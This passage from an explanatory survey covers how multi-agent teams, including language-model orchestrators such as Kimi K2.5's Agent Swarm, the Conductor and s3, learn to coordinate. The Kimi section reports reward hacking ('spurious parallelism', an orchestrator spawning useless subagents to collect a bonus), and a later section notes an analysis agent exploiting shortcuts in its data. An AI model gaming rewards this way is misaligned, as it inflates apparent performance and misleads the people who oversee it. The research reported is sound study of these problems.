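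Optimism can also fail when there are two equally good solutions. Claus and Boutilier tested purely optimistic agents in a game with two outcomes worth 10 and a penalty for mismatches. Both solutions looked equally attractive to each agent, and the pair did badly. When the agents also considered how likely their partner was to choose the matching action, they found one of the good outcomes every time. In a simpler game with two equally good solutions and no penalty, ordinary learners settled on each solution in about half of the trials. Each pair had learned a convention, though it might fail with a partner from another pair.

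### Training with full information

Researchers can use more information during training than the agents will have once deployed. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the agents train together in one simulator, and the training program has access to every observation and action. A common version also trains a critic, a model that estimates how much reward the team can expect. The critic can use all the agents' information, while each agent learns to act on its own history. Researchers discard the critic after training.

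In the company report, one agent might keep searching for a settlement that another agent has already found. The critic has both histories, so it can predict that the extra search will add nothing. Over many reports, the first agent can learn to check the shared notes before a long search, even though it never sees the other agent's full history.

Lyu and colleagues proved that a critic with full information does not solve the climbing game. Once the critics are accurate, a central critic changes each agent's policy in the same way, on average, as a separate critic for each agent would. The central critic correctly values the first cell at 11. But the column agent can choose only the column, so its training averages column 1's results over the row agent's choices, and that average is still bad. The central critic's updates also vary more from one sample to the next. A single controller that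 chose both actions always found 11, but it would need every agent's information once deployed and, in a larger team, would have to choose among millions of joint actions.

### Splitting the team's value

QMIX, one of the best-known methods of this kind, makes the choice among millions of joint actions manageable. It learns a value $Q_i$ for each action of each agent and combines these into an estimate $Q_{tot}$ of the reward that the team can expect. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, impose one condition on the combination:

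$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

This means raising one agent's value can never lower the team's, so if every agent picks the action with its own highest value, together they choose the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. Ten agents with five actions each need to compare 50 individual values instead of 9.8 million joint ones. The agents can make these comparisons separately, so they don't need the combining network after training.

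A simpler method adds the individual values together, but it can't represent some easy cases. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. In any sum of individual values, the two outcomes where the agents match must have the same total as the two where they differ, but here the totals are 8 and 2. QMIX can represent this game because B is better than A whatever the partner does.

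If the reward for two As rises from 0 to 2, A becomes the better reply to A, while B is still the better reply to B. QMIX cannot represent this game exactly because its ranking of each agent's actions must stay the same whatever the partner does.

The climbing game has the same feature, and there it leads QMIX away from the best joint action. To rate the 11 highest, QMIX has to rank row 1 first for every column and column 1 first for every row, including the two cases where that choice gives a reward of −30. The best estimate of this kind has a total squared error of about 1,460 over the nine cells. An estimate that rates the 5 highest can reduce the error to about 1,000, so training to minimize the error leads away from the 11. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) concluded that QMIX can choose the wrong joint action even with perfect knowledge of the rewards and unlimited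 computation. Their remedy gives less weight to errors on poor joint actions, and they proved that with suitable weights, an idealised version always finds the best one.

Value splitting is still in wide use, and larger teams bring another difficulty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, studied what happens when a method repeatedly takes the highest of many uncertain estimates. The highest is often one that happens to be too high, so the method comes to expect too much. With $N$ agents, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions each and independent errors of typical size $\sigma$, they showed that the average overestimate is at most

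$$\sigma\sqrt{2N\ln|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Quadrupling the number of agents doubles this limit. Li and colleagues replaced the highest estimate with an average over joint actions in which one agent departs from the favoured choice. This raised QMIX's win rate from 38% to 76% in one very hard combat scenario from the video game StarCraft II.

### Crediting each agent with the difference it made

When agents write a report together and are all rewarded with its score, the agent that found a crucial lawsuit gets the same reward as the agent that spent its time changing fonts, so training reinforces both behaviors. One way to address this credit assignment problem is to compare what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

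An older technique, difference rewards, reruns the situation with that agent's action replaced by a default, such as doing nothing. This takes many extra simulations, and somebody has to choose a sensible default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both problems with a method called COMA, which uses a central critic to estimate the alternatives. An agent's credit is

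$$A^i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a')\big)$$

The first term is the team's expected reward given the actions the agents took. The second is the average of that expected reward over every action agent $i$ could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one, while the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stay the same.

Suppose an agent has three ways to look for a company's lawsuits:

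| Action | How often the agent chooses it | Expected score of the report | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the court register | 50% | 10 | +2.8 |
| Search the news | 30% | 6 | −1.2 |
| Skip the lawsuits | 20% | 2 | −5.2 |

The average score is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 2 = 7.2$. If the agent searches the court register, it gets credit of $10 - 7.2 = 2.8$, and training makes that choice more common. The agent changing fonts gets zero credit, because the report would have scored 10 whatever that agent did.

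Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the original StarCraft. A separate agent controlled each unit and saw only a small area around it. The best teams were competitive with central controllers that could see everything. COMA has been very influential, but according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), researchers no longer use it widely because newer methods tend to do better.

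Accurate credit does not lead agents to the best payoff in the climbing game either. Suppose the pair has settled at 7, and the column agent plays column 2 in 90% of rounds and each of the other columns in 5%. Against row 2, the team's average payoff is 5.1. If the column agent tries column 1, the team gets −30, so the agent's credit is −30 − 5.1 = −35.1. This credit is accurate, since the agent did make things worse, but it measures the effect of changing one agent's action alone, and reaching 11 requires both agents to change together.

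Longer jobs make credit harder to assign. Zhang argues that when a team shares a single final reward, each decision's contribution becomes harder to detect as the number of decisions grows. The two most famous successes of learned teamwork both needed more frequent rewards than a final win or loss.

### Two teams that learned to play

DeepMind trained 30 different agents at once to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game *Quake III Arena* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). Each team tries to take the other's flag, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The agents played with and against each other on randomly generated maps. They saw only the pixels on their own screens and their game points, and they could not send each other messages.

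Agents trained only on whether they won or lost learned nothing, because that signal was too rare for an agent that made thousands of choices. The researchers therefore let each agent learn how much reward to attach to events such as capturing a flag. They regularly replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, so reward schemes that led to wins spread through the population. The agents learned tactics that no designer had written. They defended their base and waited in the enemy's base for the flag to reappear. Partway through training they also learned to follow a teammate who had the flag, but they later stopped doing so.

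On maps that were new to everyone, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game, on average, than a pair of experienced human players. Two professional games testers practised against one pair for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games. The agents had an advantage partly because they tagged more accurately and reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans. But they still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level.

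The agents could also play alongside people. In a tournament separate from the testers' games, a human paired with an agent had about a 5% chance of beating two agents, while no pair of humans beat them. This is some evidence that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had not trained with, which the varied training population was meant to encourage. But it is weak evidence of good teamwork, because the mixed team nearly always lost and a strong agent would improve almost any human's side.

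OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it trained for ten months, mostly by playing against the current version of itself. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or a million billion operations per second for more than two years. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, counting as wins the 3,140 that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams found ways to beat it.

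These results come from games against human opponents. OpenAI also held an exhibition game in which both teams mixed people and copies of OpenAI Five, but one game is not enough to judge how well it works as a teammate.

Both successes fit Sutton's argument, because the teamwork came from practice on a huge scale. Yet OpenAI Five also included much human knowledge. The researchers wrote a reward that counted things like resources and deaths, and found these extra signals important for training. Hand-written rules decided which items the heroes bought. The system also played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

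Coordination was also easier than it may look. Copies of the same network controlled all five heroes, and they had nearly identical information because the game shares vision within a team. The Capture the Flag agents had a harder task in this respect, since each saw only its own screen.

Above all, games are easy to simulate and have clear scores and mostly fixed rules. A failed experiment uses some computer time and harms nobody. When the makers of Dota 2 changed the rules, OpenAI had to adapt the trained network because starting again would have cost too much. It would be much harder to train agents on the company report. The Capture the Flag agents were still refining what they knew about the game after 200,000 matches. If each attempt at the report cost 2 dollars, 200,000 attempts would cost 400,000 dollars, and somebody would still need a reliable way to score every report. Language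 models need less practice because they can already search, read and write.

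## Training language models to direct other agents

A language model can already search, read and write, so training can focus on how it manages a team. Moonshot trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model this way, with a method it calls parallel-agent reinforcement learning. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, the orchestrator can run up to 100 subagents on one job, with up to 1,500 tool calls between them. Moonshot raised the limit to 300 subagents in a later version, K2.6.

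### How Moonshot trained the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes training that adjusts only the orchestrator's own choices. The subagents are frozen copies of the model that Moonshot saved partway through training, and the orchestrator receives their answers much as it receives search results.

One reason is credit assignment. A single wrong revenue figure could lower the score of the company report, and training would then discourage the other 19 subagents' careful work as well as the mistake. The other reason is instability, because the orchestrator would have to manage a team whose abilities keep changing. Freezing the subagents removes most of this problem, although Moonshot changed them once, starting with small subagents for efficiency and switching to larger ones later.

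The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ is the score for the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is a bonus for starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is a bonus for the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the bonuses count.

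The bonus for starting subagents addresses "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back to doing everything itself. An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to delegate gives poor instructions, so its first teams may well do worse than it would have done alone. It can then stop using teams before it learns to run them well, much as the players in the climbing game settled for a safe payoff of 5.

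But this bonus can lead the orchestrator to start subagents that do nothing useful, a form of reward hacking from Zhang's list that Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this. An orchestrator could presumably still collect that bonus by assigning trivial subtasks, so it matters that Moonshot reduces the weights of both bonuses to zero over the course of training.

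Suppose the orchestrator earns a reward of 0.6 for working alone and 0.5 for using a badly run team, and the bonuses add 0.3 for using a team. Early in training, delegating earns 0.8, so the orchestrator practises it. Once the bonuses are gone, it keeps delegating only if it has learned to run a team that earns more than 0.6.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also limited how long each attempt could take. It measured this in critical steps:

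$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

An attempt consists of $T$ stages. In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents that run in parallel. Subagent $i$ takes $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ steps. The formula counts only the slowest subagent in each group, because the others finish while it is still working.

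For the company report, suppose that each company takes five steps to research, and that delegating and writing up take one step each.

| How the orchestrator divides 20 companies | Critical steps | Steps by all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 subagents with one company each | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 | 102 |
| One subagent with ten companies, ten with one each | 1 + 50 + 1 = 52 | 102 |
| No subagents | 100 + 1 = 101 | 101 |

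Under a limit of 30 critical steps, the orchestrator could not finish the job alone or by giving half the list to one subagent. It would have to learn to divide the work fairly evenly.

However, critical steps measure waiting time, not total cost. If the orchestrator started 40 subagents and assigned each company to two of them, the agents would take 202 steps in total, but there would still be only 7 critical steps.

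The practice tasks also encouraged delegation. Moonshot wrote artificial tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel. As training went on, both the orchestrator's accuracy and the number of subagents working at once rose.

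### How much the swarm gained

Moonshot calls the trained system Agent Swarm. It tested the swarm on BrowseComp, where an agent has to answer questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, and on WideSearch, where an agent has to collect many items from many sources. WideSearch is closer to the company report.

| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
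| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm tests | 41.6% | | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 17.8 points more than a single agent. But as the middle column shows, a single agent recovered 14.3 of those points by discarding its accumulated history when a long search filled its context. Subagents also keep the orchestrator's context from filling up, since each one reads its own pages and returns only what the orchestrator needs. *Kimi K2.5* itself describes the swarm as a kind of context management.

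That leaves 3.5 points for everything else, including extra computation. In the BrowseComp tests, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. The swarm needed far fewer critical steps than the agent that cleared its context, but it didn't necessarily use less computation, because the count of critical steps excludes most of the parallel work.

The clearest benefit is speed. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. The single agent took about four times as long to reach 70% as to reach 30%, while the swarm's time increased much less. A fixed pipeline would probably achieve much of this speed-up, because independent searches finish sooner when they run in parallel, regardless of how they are assigned.

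The training's contribution is less clear, because these scores compare a trained orchestrator with an agent that has no subagents. Some of the gain might come from the subagents themselves. A fairer test of learning would compare the trained orchestrator with the same model given the same subagents and a well-written prompt, but no training in delegation.

### A small model that plans for stronger ones

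An orchestrator can be less capable than its workers. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to direct seven much stronger workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models.

For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step consists of an instruction in plain language, the number of the worker that should carry it out, and a list of the earlier answers that worker may read. For one programming puzzle, the plan assigned worker 2 to find an efficient algorithm and then worker 0, which could read worker 2's answer, to turn it into Python. An ordinary program reads the plan and calls the workers in order, and the last worker's output is the answer.

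Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The Conductor wrote several plans for each problem. A plan earned a reward of 1 if it led to the right answer, 0.5 if it led to a wrong one, and 0 if the program could not read it. Training then made the choices in the above-average plans more likely.

Early in training, the Conductor gave workers sensible subtasks but didn't have them check anything. Later it began to assign a planner, write more specific instructions, tell workers to share their reasoning, and ask one worker to verify or improve another's answer. Sometimes it collected independent attempts and ended with a round of debate. Training didn't directly reward any of these habits. People had suggested some of the structure through detailed instructions and example plans in the system prompt, but the Conductor learned from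 its results which plans to use.

The finished Conductor beat the best single worker on all seven tests:

| Test | Best single worker | Conductor |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 99.0 (GPT-5) | 99.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 93.5 (GPT-5) | 94.1 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 42.2 (GPT-5) | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 82.9 (GPT-5) | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.8 (GPT-5) | 93.3 |
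| BigCodeBench (coding) | 37.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 37.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 |
| Average | 75.8 | 77.3 |

GPT-5, the strongest worker, averaged 74.8 alone, so the Conductor gained 2.5 points. A person could get about one of those points by writing a simple rule that sends BigCodeBench and science questions to Gemini and everything else to GPT-5. The other 1.5 points must come from choosing workers question by question, combining their answers, or making more calls. Some of the individual gains are tiny. On AIME, which has only 30 questions, the Conductor's advantage is less than one question, although Nielsen and colleagues repeated their tests to reduce the effect of luck.

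More calls alone don't explain the result. In one comparison, each worker had up to five chances to revise its own answer, as many calls as the Conductor's longest plan. Other comparisons tested the Conductor against four systems that used the same seven workers. One was Mixture-of-Agents, a hand-made pipeline in which models answer in layers and build on each other's answers. The Conductor did better than all of them on new questions from the four kinds of test it had trained on, and at a fraction of the cost of the more elaborate systems. This is the best evidence so far that a trained planner can beat at least some hand-made pipelines. However, several of these systems were also partly learned, since they used a program trained to choose among models or human-designed structures.

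The questions were also easier to plan for than a company report, because each had a known answer and the task did not change while the workers were working on it. The basic Conductor writes its whole plan before the first worker starts, so if the second worker on a company report discovered a merger, the remaining steps would not change to account for it.

A second version of the Conductor can respond to what its workers find. After a round of work, it receives its old plan and the resulting answer, then either writes a new plan or returns the answer to the user. Nielsen and colleagues trained it by adding one extra round to half of the attempts. This is a partial exception to Zhang's finding that no method up to May 2026 had directly trained the decision to stop. However, the reward didn't penalize extra work, so it didn't teach the Conductor to skip rounds that would neither help nor hurt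 the answer. If the Conductor doesn't stop, the process ends at a fixed cap.

### Training the whole team

Kimi's orchestrator and the Conductor use other agents almost like tools, sending each an instruction and getting back an answer. Anthropic observed in August 2026 that agents work together efficiently this way but have trouble working as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Training an orchestrator over frozen subagents gives it no practice at working with peers, and peers can learn to cooperate only if training changes all of them.

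Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, did this with teams of four agents. All four are copies of one small model, but each has its own context and can't see the others' reasoning. None of them is the leader, and they don't take turns. Each agent can send a message to one teammate or to everyone, and decides for itself when to read its messages. The team's reward is

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,u)$$

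$S$ is 1 if at least one agent finds the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the fraction of the team's total token allowance that it used. A successful team that used half its allowance gets 0.875. A team that fails gets 0 however few tokens it used, so it gains nothing by giving up early.

Jha and colleagues avoided the credit assignment problem that led Moonshot to freeze its subagents. They made no attempt to work out which agent had helped. Eight separate teams try each problem, and training compares their rewards:

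$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_g$ is the reward of team $g$, $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two teams succeed with a reward of 0.875 and six fail. Each successful team gets about +1.7 and each failed team about −0.6, and that value applies to everything the team's members wrote. An idle member of a winning team gets undeserved credit, but over thousands of attempts, habits that don't help should appear at about the same rate in winning and losing teams, so the credit and blame for them cancel out.

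The token penalty also gives the agents a reason to stop, because an agent that finishes a response without using a tool goes idle and uses no tokens until it receives a message. So by November 2026, joint training also covered the decision to stop, as did the two methods from that year that train an orchestrator or controller to stop.

### Four numbers

In the simpler of the two tasks in *s3*, four agents each receive a private number from 1 to 99, and one of them has to submit all four numbers in order. After 200 rounds of training, teams succeeded 93% of the time, compared with only 35% when the model was trained to imitate successful teams. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, teams succeeded 13% of the time, because sending a number helps only the sender's teammates. More and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many sent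 nothing.

With a shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on the sensible arrangement in which every agent announces its number once. A person could write that rule in a minute, and the prompt already contained much of it, with instructions to share numbers, keep track of the senders and wait for everyone, and an example of a message to the whole team. The small model mostly had to learn to follow these instructions reliably. A more capable model might do that without training, and a short conventional program could collect and sort the numbers every time.

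The task is still useful, partly because people can repeat the experiment cheaply. On the AI platform Hugging Face, Burtenshaw and Rasul (2026), in *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, published a recipe for it that takes about five hours on two H200 processors and costs roughly 50 dollars. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news account of the project, reports the results of their main run, which used eight processors and 75 rounds of training:

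| | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 6.6% | 82.3% |
| Tokens per attempt | 12,827 | 8,026 |
| Messages per attempt | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Teams where each agent announced its number exactly once | 4.1% | 18.2% |

The trained team also solved 26 of 32 new problems. It sent more messages than before but wrote less overall. Most teams still sent more announcements than they needed. The cheaper recipe, with 50 rounds, works less well. When Hugging Face's developers ran it on two slightly older processors, the team succeeded 60.9% of the time.

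Extra computation at the time of use can't explain this improvement. At the start of training, eight attempts at a problem produced at least one success 37.5% of the time and used about 103,000 tokens. After training, one attempt succeeded 82.3% of the time and used about 8,000 tokens. But no agent can solve this task alone, so the experiment can't show whether a team is better than a single agent.

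Larger teams also had trouble. Jha and colleagues trained with four agents and tested with up to 16, without further training. At eight agents, the trained teams succeeded more than 20 times as often as those that had learned by imitation, but at 16 no method did well. If each number reaches a particular agent and gets recorded correctly 90% of the time, the agent ends up with all the numbers with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%, in a team of four, but only $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, in a team of 16. A large team therefore needs much more reliable communication to succeed as often as a small one.

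### A maze that one agent could solve

The other task in *s3* is a better test of whether teamwork is worth the trouble. Four agents look for the exit in separate copies of the same branching maze, and the team succeeds when any of them finds it. Independent agents are strong competition here. If one agent succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $N$ succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

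If each agent solves a problem with probability $p = 0.4$, at least one of four agents working independently will solve it 87% of the time. A team has to beat that figure to show that its members are helping each other. Jha and colleagues therefore compared the team with single agents trained on the same problems, with the same number of practice runs and the same allowance per agent.

With four agents, the team's advantage was too small to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With six, the team was ahead by about seven percentage points. In larger groups, independent agents almost always found the exit too, so communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed. Six trained teammates did nearly as well as eight independent agents.

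The messages helped. Every copy of the maze lists its doors in the same order, so agents with the same habits tend to try the same door. Teams that trained without messages searched many of the same rooms, and their success rate was 19 points lower. Teams with messages claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished.

However, the agents had seen this done in scripted demonstrations, which Jha and colleagues used to train the model before reinforcement learning began. In the demonstrations, four explorers announced their branches, reported dead ends and turned back from branches that a teammate had found empty. Without this training, teams did much worse and had no significant advantage over independent agents. So in the maze, people designed the way to divide the search, and the agents got better at it with practice. Agents did about as well without a shared reward, when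 each was rewarded only for reaching the exit itself, because teammates' reports still helped it find the exit.

Jha and colleagues point out that they used small models and only one training run per condition, so some results may change with more runs. Their trained agents also made mistakes that a good protocol might catch, such as trusting a report that nobody had checked.

### Larger teams and fixed roles

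Other researchers have trained teams with more built-in structure. Avalon-M1, a 2026 project that Jha and colleagues discuss, trains a 120-billion-parameter model to run whole organizations. One agent acts as chief executive, hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles and can fire them, and all the agents learn from a collective reward. The experiment is much larger than the maze one, but it lacks a comparison with a single agent trained on the same tasks. A single agent allowed to think for longer and use as many tokens as the organization recovered about three fifths of the gain. The reward also penalised organizations that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, so the size of the team isn't good evidence that the task needed that many agents.

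Fixed roles make attempts harder to compare. Suppose one agent writes code and another writes tests for it. By the second turn, the coder's instructions include whatever the tester wrote, which differs from one attempt to the next. A coder with a helpful tester may then look better than an equally good coder with a confusing one. *Stronger-MAS* gives this as a reason the usual group comparison fails for teams with roles. Its software, PettingLLMs, groups the comparisons by agent and by turn, so a coder's work is compared with other coders' work from the same turn.

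### What people still designed

In all of these systems, people built the means of coordination before training started. Kimi's orchestrator can learn when to delegate because Moonshot gave it a tool for creating subagents, rewarded it for using that tool, and chose practice tasks that suited a team. The subagents always return their results to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator could not learn in training whether some jobs might go better if the subagents talked to each other. The Conductor can choose which agents read which answers, but only within five steps.

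The teams in *s3* had more freedom, but the researchers' choices still affected what the agents could learn. They gave the agents random names and listed teammates in random order, so that no team could settle on having agent 1 collect the numbers. They also split long stretches of writing into pieces, so that one agent couldn't use the processors while its teammates waited. The prompt suggested useful kinds of messages.

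Learning still matters, because the Conductor learned which questions needed a second opinion, and Kimi's orchestrator learned how many subagents a particular search was worth, without hand-written rules for either decision. Designers find such judgements hard to write down. But the experiments mostly compared these systems with single agents, independent copies or other trained systems. Only the Conductor was compared with hand-made pipelines, and those were general methods that nobody had tailored to the tests. A pipeline built by an engineer who knew the task and had the same models and budget would be harder to beat.

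The tasks also suited training because a program could usually check whether the answer was right. For open-ended work, Moonshot trains K2.5 partly on grades from other models, which assess qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. It uses several grading guides to make the grading harder to exploit.

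## The middle position: learned behaviour inside designed limits

Moonshot's orchestrator and the Conductor operate within limits partly because training needs some arrangement to start from. People who hold the middle position would want limits even if training didn't need them. They would let training or automatic search determine how to divide the work, subject to one of two kinds of limit. The first requires the result to be explicit, such as a program, a plan or a page of instructions, so that a person or a checking program can read it before agents act on it. The second lets agents coordinate however they have learned to, while people control the channels they can write to, the tools they can use, and the checks their work has to pass.

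A search can settle on one explicit workflow for a whole kind of task, or a model can write a new explicit plan for every task. The single workflow is easier to check, because an engineer has time to read it but not thousands of plans.

### Searching for a workflow

AFlow, a system from 2024, searches for workflows automatically. It represents a workflow as a short program that calls language models in some order, together with a file of the prompts they receive. The search repeats four steps:

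1. It picks one of the best workflows so far, partly at random, so that an early leader doesn't take over the search.
2. A language model reads that workflow's code and past scores and proposes a change, such as adding a checker or rewriting a prompt.
3. The new workflow runs on a set of practice tasks.
4. The search records the score and the cost, then starts again.

At the end, AFlow returns the best workflow and discards the rest. No model's parameters change. Everything the search learned is in the code and prompts, which an engineer can read, edit and test like any other software.

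Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, kept the workflows that AFlow would have thrown away, because a single winner can't show what the failures had in common. They completed 1,701 searches of 20 rounds each. Every workflow combined six building blocks:

| Building block | How it works | Average score of workflows that used it | Average cost per 20 puzzles |
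|---|---|---|---|
| Shared document | Workers take turns adding to one document | 23% | $0.25 |
| Debate with moderator | As in debate, with a moderator's comments after each round | 19% | $0.19 |
| Debate | Workers read each other's proposals and revise their own | 18% | $0.13 |
| Star | Workers answer alone, and one agent combines the answers | 16% | $0.13 |
| Star with coordinator | Workers answer alone, and a coordinator directs each round | 16% | $0.24 |
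| Sequence | One agent works through a chain of prompts | 14% | $0.14 |

The workers were two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no tools and at most 20 calls per puzzle. The full GPT-5.4 proposed the changes. The puzzles came in 30 types, including Sudoku and mazes, and a program checked every answer. Cadet and colleagues dropped four types of sliding-tile puzzle that no workflow solved, and the workflows that failed to run. That left 28,568 workflows on 26 types of puzzle. Running the workflows cost roughly $4,450, or about two thirds of a cent per puzzle, excluding the model that proposed the changes.

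To extract general rules, the researchers had another AI agent write programs that predicted a workflow's score from its code and prompts. The agent found some shortcuts. It used the round number as a clue, because later workflows descend from better parents, and it used the average score on each puzzle. The researchers hid the round numbers and banned the averages, then tested the remaining patterns on searches that the agent had not seen. Three patterns held up:

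- Workflows with a shared document scored higher, typically by 13.5 percentage points.
- Workflows that began with a star scored lower, typically by 4.5 points.
- Workflows with longer prompts than usual scored higher, typically by 11.8 points. Cadet and colleagues don't credit length itself, since longer prompts also tend to be more specific.

These patterns come from the 13 types of puzzle where scores were predictable enough to study. They are also correlations, because the search chose which workflows got a shared document. Those workflows used about twice as much computation as debates, which may explain part of their advantage. Still, the result agrees with the travel-planning experiment, where a shared notebook reduced invented details more than an orchestrator did.

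The rule against stars probably doesn't apply to the company report. Workers in a star never see each other's progress, which is a disadvantage in Sudoku because one wrong digit spoils the puzzle. The profiles of 20 companies are mostly independent, and Kimi's swarm saved time by having subagents research independent topics separately. Because the rule is written in plain words, an engineer can see this difference before applying it.

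### How much the workflows gained

Cadet and colleagues compared the workflows with a single call to GPT-5.4. Their study contains two different averages for the same puzzles, one in this comparison and a lower one in the summary of all the workflows:

| Puzzle | One GPT-5.4 call | Average workflow, in the comparison | Average workflow, in the summary | Best workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in ordinary language | 10.0% | 89.1% | 56.1% | 100% |
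| Magic square | 3.3% | 35.9% | 13.1% | 65% |
| Stack permutation | 46.7% | 84.9% | 50.8% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 58.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% | 100% |
| Zebra logic puzzle | 51.7% | 37.7% | 18.4% | 100% |

The gain on navigation is large by either average. On stack permutation, there is hardly any gain by the lower average, and on Sudoku and the zebra puzzles, the average workflow did worse than one call. The workflows were at a disadvantage, though, because their workers were weaker models than GPT-5.4.

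However, a single call is a weak baseline for a workflow that may use 20. If one call solves a puzzle 10% of the time, 20 independent calls have a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, chance of solving it at least once. The real figure would be lower because repeated attempts by one model tend to share mistakes. Something would also have to pick out the right answer, but a finished Sudoku is easy to check. A fairer test would give GPT-5.4 the same 20 calls to try, check and try again.

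The best scores overstate the workflows' ability even more. For most types of puzzle, the best score is the highest of more than a thousand, and each workflow was scored on the same 20 puzzles that its search was trying to solve. If 1,000 workflows could each solve half of all such puzzles, about six would solve at least 16 out of 20 by luck. The study is much better evidence about which workflows beat others than about whether any of them beats one good model with an equal budget.

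### A new plan for every task

A workflow found by search gives an easy question as many agents as a hard one, unless somebody or something has built in a way to tell them apart. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, instead trained a language model to write a separate plan for each task. The plan lists the agents, and for each one it states a duty, a model size (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters) and the earlier agents whose output it will read. Their example plan for a mathematics problem looks like this:

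| Step | Duty | Model size | Reads the output of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extract the known quantities and the question | Small | Nobody |
| 2 | Turn the quantities into equations | Medium | Step 1 |
| 2 | Check that each number has the right unit | Small | Step 1 |
| 3 | Do the arithmetic | Medium | Both agents in step 2 |
| 4 | Check the arithmetic and give the answer | Medium | The arithmetic and the unit check |

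Ordinary software checks the plan before any agent runs. It rejects a plan that lacks a required field, names an unknown role or size, uses the same name for two agents, or has no agent to give the final answer. Agents can read output only from earlier steps, so two agents can't end up waiting for each other. After training, at least 99.4% of plans passed this check on each of six tests. The software can't check whether the assigned duties would together solve the task, so a plan for the company report could pass without assigning the lawsuits to anyone.

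The planner first learned from examples of valid plans. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each plan with

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{tok}} B - \lambda_{\text{str}}\,\Omega$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ measures whether the answer was right. $B$ is a bonus for using few tokens, with larger models' tokens counting for more. The bonus is smaller when the answer is wrong. $\Omega$ grows with the number of agents, connections and steps. Plans that fail the software's checks get a negative reward.

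Training compares plans in two ways. It scores several plans for the same task and makes the choices in the better ones more likely, as the training in *s3* did with teams. This gives every part of a plan the same credit, so Chen and colleagues added comparisons between plans that differ in one place. The altered plan drops one connection, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or uses the next smaller model. The signal is the difference in reward:

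$$\Delta R = R(\text{original plan}) - R(\text{altered plan})$$

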